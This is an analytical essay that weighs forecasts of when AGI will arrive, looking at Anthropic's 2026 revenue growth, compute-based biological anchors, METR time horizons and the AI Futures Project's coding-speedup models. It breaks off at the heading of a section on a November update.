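### When growth curves flatten

Sceptics about AI often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Scott Alexander agreed in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but replied that we can't tell from this when the levelling off will begin.

In three cases, forecasters predicted too soon that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that yearly additions of solar power would stop growing, but they continued to grow. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, a business school, fitted flattening curves to a graph by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The next model released exceeded the team's forecast.

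Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts of flattening had failed, though he included one trend that did level off, the airspeed record. The forecasts of American energy use failed in the opposite way, by predicting too much growth. The EIA retrospective avoids selecting examples by outcome because it covers all of the agency's main projections. Using the same model, the agency overestimated total energy use in 81 percent of comparisons and coal-fired electricity in 98 percent, but underestimated solar power in about 80 percent and wind in about 84 percent.

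These errors arose partly because EIA's main projections assume no change in the law. Congress kept extending wind and solar tax credits that the projections assumed would expire on schedule, and new efficiency rules held down energy use. The errors are therefore weak evidence about whether forecasters are generally too quick or too slow to expect a curve to flatten.

Alexander thought the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. When we can't, he proposed defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. More generally, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so its chance of lasting at least two more was 7/9. Alexander therefore gave a 22 percent chance that it would end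 sooner. He argued that anyone more confident than this that progress will soon stop should have a model of why.

The rule gives mixed results on the older cases. Dupree and West had about two decades of steady growth to go on and forecast nearly three decades ahead, so the rule would have given their trend about a 42 percent chance of lasting that long, which is a sensible amount of doubt about a forecast that proved far too high. Von Foerster's curve had fitted for 1,958 years, and the rule would have given it only a 2 percent chance of breaking within the next 40, but it broke within ten. One failure does not refute a rule that allows for a 2 percent chance, especially when the failure is famous because it was so spectacular. But population estimates from the distant past were little guide to how families would behave once contraception was cheap and most children survived, so the length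 of the record made the trend look safer than it was.

For Anthropic's revenue to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, its tenfold growth would have to continue for as long as it has already lasted. Under the rule, the chance of that is 50 percent. Alexander was writing about AI capabilities and did not make this calculation. He also offered the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and we know something about what limits revenue, much as the California commission knew that few houses were left without air conditioning.

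## The AI revenue argument against the 2026 figures

The revenue argument assumed that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. Revenue grew faster than that over the first ten months of 2026 as a whole, but it has grown more slowly than that since May.

### Ten months of revenue

The best source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as later amended. The company had to file this form with American regulators before it could sell shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the first version, from 26 October, left the run rate blank. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a November amendment gave the run rate as about $81 billion as of 31 October. That was $10 billion more than on 30 September, so the September figure was about $71 billion.

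Willison collected the run rates Anthropic announced for earlier months, including one of more than $47 billion in May. The July figure comes from a press report, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

| Date | Run rate ($ billion) | Tenfold path from $9 billion | Run rate divided by path |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 6 April 2026 | over 30 | 16 | 1.8 |
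| May 2026 | over 47 | about 21 | 2.2 |
| End of July 2026 | over 65 | 34 | 1.9 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 71 | 51 | 1.4 |
| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | 61 | 1.3 |

Tenfold yearly growth multiplies revenue by 10^(10/12), or 6.8, in ten months, which turns $9 billion into about $61 billion. Anthropic's revenue was a third above that. In May, it had been more than twice what tenfold yearly growth would have produced by then.

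Revenue has to rise by 21 percent a month to grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9 percent in August and September combined, and by 14 percent in October. Twelve months of growth at October's rate would multiply revenue by 4.9. Growth from the end of July to the end of October annualises to 2.4-fold.

A single month is an unreliable basis for either figure. Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days' usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription fees. If usage in those 28 days was 5 percent above normal, the run rate could be up to $4 billion too high, which is 40 percent of October's gain. Anthropic cautions that nobody outside the company has verified the run rate and that it is not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

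Booked revenue is steadier. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, which is growth of 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. The tenfold trend was therefore real and did not depend on how the company calculates run rates. It will almost certainly hold for 2026 too. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and would reach ten times its 2025 revenue even if it booked 25% less in the fourth quarter than in the third.

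That yearly total will hide the slowdown within the year. Revenue grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.47-fold from the second to the third. Four quarters of growth at the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.6.

Some reports in September put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion, which fits neither the $71 billion implied by the filing nor the booked revenue. At that rate, September alone would have brought in about $8.3 billion of the $16.96 billion Anthropic booked for the quarter. That leaves only $8.6 billion for July and August together, or about $52 billion a year, even though the run rate had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July. The reported figure may be the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which You and Bye put at $105 billion in August.

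Anthropic warns in the amended filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* lists some of the company's reasons, including that the market may mature and that customers may spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models. Companies have legal reasons to put every plausible risk in such a document, so the warning is weak evidence about when growth will slow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the weak third quarter mainly on a temporary period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. The October figure, which came out after he wrote this, supports him so far.

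### Which companies to compare it with

A forecast for 2026 based on the record of other technology companies would have been badly wrong. You and Bye note that such companies very rarely grow by more than 100 percent a year once they earn over $1 billion. On that record, Anthropic would have ended 2026 with a run rate of at most about $18 billion, but it passed that level in the first quarter.

People in the 2026 debate looked for other exceptions. One recalled that the video-calling company Zoom had doubled its revenue every quarter for a while from a run rate above $1 billion, and that the vaccine maker Moderna had multiplied its revenue by 2.5 in a single quarter from $7 billion. Both grew this fast because of the Covid pandemic, and their growth soon collapsed. The same person mentioned that the chipmaker Nvidia was still doubling its revenue every year at more than $100 billion, but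 Nvidia's growth also comes from AI, so it is hardly a separate case.

The AI companies are another reference class, though a very small one. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, which annualises to 7.5-fold. They think growth may have been slowing within 2026, because the total nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again.

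The combined figure matters because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic had about 30 percent of the two companies' revenue at the end of 2025 and about 62 percent by August. Its revenue grew 7.2-fold in that time, the product of 3.5-fold growth in the total and 2.1-fold growth in its share. Its share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it can grow at most another 1.6-fold. After that, Anthropic can grow tenfold a year only if the total does too, and the total has not grown tenfold in any calendar year from 2024 on.

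These shares are approximate because the companies count revenue differently. When customers use a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only the part the cloud provider passes on. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would under a common standard. It affects growth rates less, unless the proportion of sales through cloud platforms changes.

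You and Bye consider two explanations for the surge. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a single spurt of growth. OpenAI had a similar spurt with ChatGPT, when its revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 and then only tripled in 2024. Alternatively, AI may keep reaching such thresholds until it has transformed the whole economy.

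The 2026 figures are strong evidence against ordinary growth, but they hardly help to choose between these two explanations. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gave ordinary growth a 90 percent chance, a temporary spurt 8 percent, and growth that continues through the whole economy 2 percent. A year like 2026 might have had a 1 percent chance under ordinary growth and a 30 percent chance under each of the others. The forecaster should then revise the three chances to about 23, 62 and 15 percent. Continued growth has become more than seven times as likely as it was, but a temporary spurt is still four times as likely as continued growth.

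It would help to know whether each improvement in AI brings in new spending. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports Anthropic's claims that every new version of Claude has increased its sales and that models less than six months old earned over 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. The second claim is weak evidence of new spending, because customers usually switch to the newest model even when they are not spending more.

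Growth may also be limited by how much customers can spend. Anthropic reports in the filing a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times what they did a year earlier. At that rate, a company whose annual spending rose from $1 million to $9 million would be spending $729 million two years later. Few customers could afford that, so tenfold growth would increasingly have to come from new customers or from replacing much of what firms now spend on staff.

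One objection is that these comparisons mean little because no company in the reference classes ever came close to the size of the world economy. World output is about $117 trillion a year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Walmart's revenue of about $700 billion is 0.6 percent of that, and $10 trillion would be 8.5 percent. AI could in principle do any job, so an AI company might outgrow every earlier company, but defenders of the revenue argument cannot point to one that has. No company has grown from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in revenue, so for that range we have to ask what would limit revenue.

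Stock analysts expect Anthropic's revenue growth to slow sharply. The German investment article *Anthropic Aktie* reports a survey of 13 analysts, whose consensus was that the company's booked revenue would grow 2.3-fold, from $54.6 billion in 2026 to $126.9 billion in 2027. The highest estimate for 2027 was $153.9 billion, compared with about $546 billion if revenue grew tenfold again.

### More revenue from each unit of computing

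If Anthropic's computing capacity only triples each year, tenfold revenue growth requires each unit of capacity to bring in 3.3 times as much as the year before.

Something close to this happened in 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months was 4.3 times as large as a year earlier. Revenue was 13 times as large. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of this spending therefore tripled, from about 58 cents in the first nine months of 2025 to $1.77 in the same months of 2026.

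The improvement did not continue through the year. Sacra gives revenue of $2.08 per dollar of computing expense in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which suggests it was short of computing power. Dollars are an imperfect measure, since a higher price per chip lowers the ratio even if each chip earns as much as before.

A company can earn more from the same computing power in several ways. It can move computing power from research to paying customers, until they are using nearly all of it. Someone who replied to the revenue argument credited this shift with much of Anthropic's past growth. The company can also run its models more efficiently, or sell work that is worth more to the customer.

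If revenue grew tenfold and computing capacity threefold in each of the next two years, revenue per unit of computing would have to rise elevenfold. Anthropic would then earn about $19 for each dollar of computing, if computing cost the same as now. Customers would pay that much only if no rival offered something nearly as good for less, and rivals currently do. Hürriyet Daily News cites estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones, and that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of quality has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024.

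Revenue can rise even as prices for old capabilities fall, because customers also pay for new ones. On Vercel, a platform that passes requests to many models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. A much more capable Claude might justify charging $19 for a dollar's worth of computing by doing the work of highly paid experts in minutes. This is probably the best defense of the trend, but it assumes the conclusion if that Claude has to be AGI.

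Anthropic could also avoid the constraint by adding capacity faster, and it has committed about $900 billion to doing so, mostly for years after 2028. If capacity grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, revenue per unit of capacity would only have to double each year.

### How much AI could earn without being AGI

The link premise, that $10 trillion a year in AI revenue requires AGI, needs a separate test because the 2026 figures would be the same whether or not it was true.

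The main supporting argument is that Anthropic would have to sell Claude to nearly every industry to earn $10 trillion, and provide enough value in each for customers to pay that much. If Claude still lacked some important human ability, it would be of limited use in every job that needs that ability, and this would keep revenue below $10 trillion.

The cheaper AI is, the more work it must be able to do to earn a given revenue, which makes this argument stronger. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers created about $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. If customers paid half as much for AI as for the people it replaced, $10 trillion in revenue would mean AI doing work now worth $20 trillion, or half of all knowledge work. If they paid a quarter as much, the same revenue would mean AI doing all knowledge work.

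A sceptic in the 2026 debate imagined the opposite case, a single AI company with no competition. The sceptic guessed that people already spend roughly $10 trillion on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar services. An AI that was better than nearly every human expert in those fields could take over much of that spending even if it was poor at comedy, plumbing or AI research. The sceptic thought a system slightly better than today's could reach $10 trillion in revenue after another decade of spreading through the economy.

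Another participant argued that Claude might earn a tenth of world output while skilled manual workers, such as electricians and nurses, still did their jobs largely without it. This would count against the link premise if AGI had to be able to control robots, but the author's definition doesn't require that. It is based on who contributes more to AI research.

A defender of the argument largely accepted the point about slow adoption and narrowed the link premise to the next few years. AI only slightly better than today's might eventually earn $10 trillion, but not by 2029, because companies would not have time to build products around it, reorganise industries and outcompete established firms. A system that could step into any professional's job would need much less of this preparation.

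The narrower premise is more plausible than the original. It also avoids an objection that someone raised jokingly by asking whether tractors would count as AGI to people in the Middle Ages. Over several centuries, an economy can grow so much that a single industry earns more than the whole medieval world did, even if its machines aren't intelligent, but economies don't grow that much in three years.

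However, narrowing the link premise makes the trend premise harder to believe. If new products, reorganisation and competition take years, they will also delay revenue from AGI. Hospitals would still have to change their procedures, and governments might have to change laws before an AI could sign off on a bridge. For Anthropic to be earning $10 trillion by the end of 2028, AGI would have to arrive well before then, or face almost none of the obstacles that hold weaker systems back. The defender can reasonably claim that the obstacles would be smaller for AGI, but the argument requires them to be very large for weaker systems and very small for AGI.

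### Moving the threshold

A critic of the lower end of the range thought that $100 billion in revenue was far too little to suggest AGI, since Walmart and Toyota each bring in several times as much. The critic wanted at least $1 trillion, and preferably close to $10 trillion. Someone replied that Walmart's revenue mostly comes from capturing a large share of what people would buy anyway, whereas AI creates something new. This reply is not very convincing, because firms that use AI in place of call centres or junior programmers are also redirecting money they would have spent anyway.

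You and Bye give a reason to think that even $1 trillion is too low, at least for the industry as a whole. They expect that if AI keeps improving for another year and the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops in August 2027, because firms would keep finding uses for existing AI.

How much the choice of threshold matters depends on growth. Starting from $81 billion on 31 October 2026, Anthropic would reach the three thresholds on these dates:

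| Yearly growth from then on | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 4.9-fold (October's pace) | December 2026 | mid-2028 | November 2029 |
| 2.4-fold (August to October) | January 2027 | September 2029 | spring 2032 |
| Twofold | February 2027 | mid-2030 | October 2033 |
| 25 percent | October 2027 | early 2038 | 2048 |

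Moving the threshold from $100 billion to $10 trillion delays the date by more than five years, instead of two, if revenue grows at the average pace of the latest three months. If revenue grows 25 percent a year, the delay is more than twenty years.

Growth would more likely slow in stages than stay at any one of these rates. You and Bye describe one such path, on which yearly growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50 percent, and finally to the 20 to 30 percent typical of mature technology giants. If Anthropic spent one year at each of the first three rates and then grew by 25 percent a year, its revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2031 and $10 trillion in 2041.

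Anthropic reaches $100 billion by the end of 2027 in every row of the table, so passing that mark would be little evidence about AGI. It would confirm that the company had kept growing quickly for a fourth year. If one company could earn up to, say, $500 billion without AGI, forecasts of near and distant AGI imply different revenues only above that level.

A break in the trend would be just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic ended 2027 at $250 billion, the revenue argument's date of 2028 would lose most of its support, but AGI could still arrive that year. OpenAI might build it first, or Anthropic might build it but lack the chips to sell it widely.

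### Two other uses of the same data

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated that AI revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is nearly the size of today's world economy, so the link premise is much safer than at $10 trillion. It is hard to imagine AI earning that much while people still do most of the work.

The higher threshold requires a longer extrapolation. To reach $100 trillion from the $30 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI were earning together at the end of 2025, revenue has to grow about 3.9-fold a year for six years. This is much less than tenfold, and close to the two companies' combined growth rate in 2024 and 2025. By August 2026 they were earning $105 billion, ahead of the roughly $70 billion this path implies. That revenue would still have to grow about 950-fold, so almost all of the forecast remains untested. Because the extrapolation uses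 slower growth, it reaches $10 trillion in about spring 2030, more than a year later than the revenue argument does, and that figure is the whole industry's revenue instead of one company's.

You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match the current size of the world economy in about six years. They call this a very naive extrapolation and do not consider it a reasonable forecast. They conclude that either growth will slow within those six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

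This argument avoids circularity because it uses a link premise but not the trend premise. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can accept it and expect the slowdown. The link is also weaker than the one in the revenue argument, since an industry could reshape the economy without any of its products being AGI.

But both possibilities can come true. If combined revenue only doubled every year from August 2026, that would be a clear slowdown, yet revenue would still pass $10 trillion in early 2033. Even at 50 percent annual growth, it would pass $1 trillion in 2032. A sceptic who expects AI to remain an ordinary industry therefore has to predict that growth will fall a long way within a few years, not just that it will eventually slow.

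## Arguments from computing power and benchmark trends

Forecasters used computing power to predict AGI decades before any AI company had revenue to extrapolate. They predicted that computers would reach a certain power, or that AI would reach a certain test score, and inferred that AGI or fully automated programming would follow.

### As powerful as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made such a forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing a program needed to detect edges and movement in an image as well as the human retina does. He then scaled that up to the size of the whole brain and got about 10 trillion calculations a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

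Computers improved even faster than that. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner ran at a hundred times Moravec's figure and cost about ten times his price, yet nobody knew how to make it do what people do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists his expectation of humanlike computers by about 2010 among the failures. He was right about the trend but wrong to assume that the computing power would be sufficient.

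The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed more time for software. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, which he thought $1,000 would buy by about 2020, but he did not expect human-level AI until 2029. He expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying how it works. That is at least an argument for the sufficiency premise. But AI has since advanced mainly by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, with little help from brain scans, so if AGI arrives in 2029, his date will have been right partly by luck.

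### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, while Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one. Her four-part 2020 draft report forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The first is the computing requirement, which she anchored to biology in several ways. If the brain does 10^15 calculations a second and a child takes about a billion seconds to grow up, a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 calculations. Evolution took something like 10^41, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors. She also estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which falls between these two figures. That amount depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback,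 so she used three versions. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent, evolution 10 percent, the three neural network versions 65 percent together, and an anchor based on genome size 10 percent. She assigned the last 10 percent to the possibility that all of these were too low.

The other three parts are trends. The price of computing halves about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it levels off at about 1 percent of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years.

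Round numbers close to hers show how the parts combine. Suppose the training would take 10^34 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and a dollar bought 10^17 calculations in 2020. By mid-2042, a dollar buys about 500 times as many, and a company can spend about $400 billion, which pays for 2 × 10^31 calculations. Better algorithms have by then cut the requirement about 500-fold, also to 2 × 10^31, so 2042 is the first year anyone can afford the training. Cotra combined all her anchors this way and got a median of about 2050.

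As in the revenue argument, growth turns a large uncertainty about the threshold into a much smaller one about the date. In this example, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by only about twelve years, even though spending is near its ceiling by 2042 and cheaper computing and better algorithms have to make up almost all of the difference. A mistake about a single growth rate can move the date almost as much. If algorithms halve the requirement every eight months instead of every two and a half years, the date moves from 2042 to early 2032.

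### Does the brain fix the requirement?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long attack on the report. He argued that the brain's computing power is what one design needs, and that AI researchers will be using another. An engineer can't work out how big an engine a plane needs from how hard a goose's muscles work. He expected AGI to come from methods that nobody had found yet, so he thought neither a biological anchor nor the recent progress of existing methods could be used to estimate how much computing those would take. He also thought it suspicious that such forecasts so often put AGI about thirty years away.

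Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied later that month. He read the report less as a prediction of how people would build AGI than as a loose upper limit on how long it would take. If training on an enormous scale would work even with fairly unoriginal methods, a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to the worry that the anchors are too high, but it doesn't help if the training would fail for some other reason, for example because nobody can give the network enough feedback on work that takes months to judge. Karnofsky's upper limit depends on the premise that training on that scale would be enough, and the main support for that premise in 2021 was that larger networks had kept getting better.

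Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026. He thought Cotra's most disputed assumption, that more computing would keep making AI more capable, had held up well, but that her date now looked much too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander attributed the error mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Later measurements suggested that the computing requirement had been halving about every eight months, which is why the example above uses that figure.

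One of his readers suggested that Cotra may instead have felt some pressure to reach a respectable date. If so, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have led her to adjust something else. The reader didn't claim to know which explanation was true. Such pressure is hard to rule out for any model with several uncertain inputs, and the issue came up again when forecasters later compared their own methods.

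We can compare the price, spending and algorithm trends with what happened, but that doesn't test the anchors themselves. We can't find out whether 10^34 calculations was about right until somebody builds the AI.

### How long a task AI can do

Many forecasters have since replaced computing power with a measure of what AI can do. For the best-known measure, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR calls the task length at which that chance is 50 percent the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes for each.

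To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon that would count as automated coding. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. A horizon of 16 hours would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after seven doublings, which take 28 months at the faster rate and just over four years at the slower one.

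In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Few of those tasks would take a person that long. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its chance of success drops to half, and one or two long tasks can change the result a great deal. METR might also have to guess how long such a task takes people, if few have finished it.

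In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much uncertainty about the time humans take to complete tasks affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift a forecast by about five months either way. METR may also have given the harder tasks to its stronger people, which would affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

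### Which tasks, and how long?

The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies as on METR's. The horizon on easy-to-check tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times the horizon on ordinary work, which amounts to almost two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

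Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work is growing. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, whose internal progress was at the centre of that autumn's debate. Redwood Research disagrees that the gap is growing quickly, but both hold that AI does worse on ordinary work than on the test. This is a problem for anyone who takes a date for automated research directly from METR's chart.

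Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly argues that the trends forecasters often extend mostly track what is easy to measure rather than how close AI is to doing AI research. METR has begun to address this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that the updated set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

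People also disagree about how long the horizon has to be. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* accompanied a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It predicts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Those tasks include running experiments but not choosing them. An engineer's longest projects might take a year, which suggests a horizon of about a year. Someone in a later discussion objected that finishing year-long projects is only a minimum requirement for automating research, which also involves managing people and deciding what to work on. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, was unsure whether any finite horizon would correspond to automated coding.

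### The shape of the curve

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the AI 2027 timelines model, much of it about the shape of the growth curve. The forecasters had given a large probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes about 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total.

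| Horizon to reach, starting from 16 hours | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 12 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years | 41 months | 26 months |
| A hundred working years | 54 months | 30 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 40 months |

On the second curve, the starting point hardly affects the forecast date, and neither does the threshold once it is long. An AI starting with a horizon of one minute, almost a thousand times shorter, would reach a working year in 33 months instead of 21. Titotal objected that a forecast so insensitive to current AI ability comes mostly from the assumed curve, and that the data gave little reason to choose it. The curve also fitted the past badly when run backwards. Like von Foerster's population formula, it reaches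 infinity on a fixed date.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that people can do tasks of any length if they have enough time, so an AI that matched them would have no finite horizon. To reach that point, the horizon would at some stage have to grow faster than any steady exponential. He also thought that going from one-week to two-week tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

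The first of these reasons depends on AI matching people at some date, so it is nearly circular when used against someone who doubts that this will happen. It also does not establish when the curve begins to bend. Even someone who expects AGI in 2060 can agree that the horizon must eventually rise sharply. The second reason does not depend on that assumption, because one could test it by studying which skills longer tasks require, but it does not show that 10 percent is the right figure.

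The forecasters later acknowledged how much their forecast depends on this choice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier models had, in large part because they expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 they called the time-horizon method serviceable but said it had huge weaknesses, because people's differing views about the curve lead to vastly different dates.

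### Three anchors

The August 2026 model still uses the time horizon as one of three ways to estimate the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers. The other two are revenue and coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

In the simplest version of the speed-up method, the forecasters extrapolate the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1x means that AI does not help at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

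| Inputs, with Kokotajlo's figures otherwise unchanged | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2x now, doubling every 5 months, 20x needed | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x now | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x now | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold matters less here than with time horizons, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. But nobody knows the present speed-up very well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found a speed-up between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x.

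The growth rate rests partly on the same surveys. The answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher who thought growth was slower.

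Surveys like these can be far off. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12x. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculated that if AI made researchers even 7x faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 percent of them rather than give up its best models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep using the newest AI, which he translates into a speed-up of about 1.3x. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes any speed-up that GPT-5.2 already provided.

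The revenue method links revenue to general AI capability, then estimates how much revenue the leading company would have when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters admitted that the method leaves out other causes of growth, such as moving computing power from research to customers, and tried to allow for them by assuming slower growth.

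### Do three methods make three pieces of evidence?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head, and the group then calculated the results.

The three methods use different measurements, but they all feed into the same larger model. Each method sets how capable AI has to be before it counts as an Automated Coder. The model then uses the same assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation to estimate when AI will reach that level. If data centres take longer to build than the group expects, all three dates will be too early.

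Suppose each method is typically wrong by two years. Averaging the three dates would reduce the typical error to about 1.2 years if the methods' errors were unrelated, but only to just under 1.9 years if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the second and third methods would add very little. We cannot tell from close agreement which case we are in, because methods that share a mistake also agree.

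The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods. In a note, they said they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they had tried their best not to look at the results while choosing. But Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before he set his own inputs for it. This was a small breach, and the group deserves credit for reporting it. Still, people who have forecast the same event for years know roughly which inputs lead to early dates without running a model. A better check would be to ask people who had never published a forecast to choose the inputs for one method each.

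Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method, which has the advantage of comparing an old forecast with later events. The group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027, and at 75 percent of that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method still relies partly on the measurements behind the other methods, including the coding speed-up, so treating it as fully separate would count some of the same evidence twice.

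The forecasters adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with AI 2027, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thought his instinct had been better than the model. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent.

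### The November update

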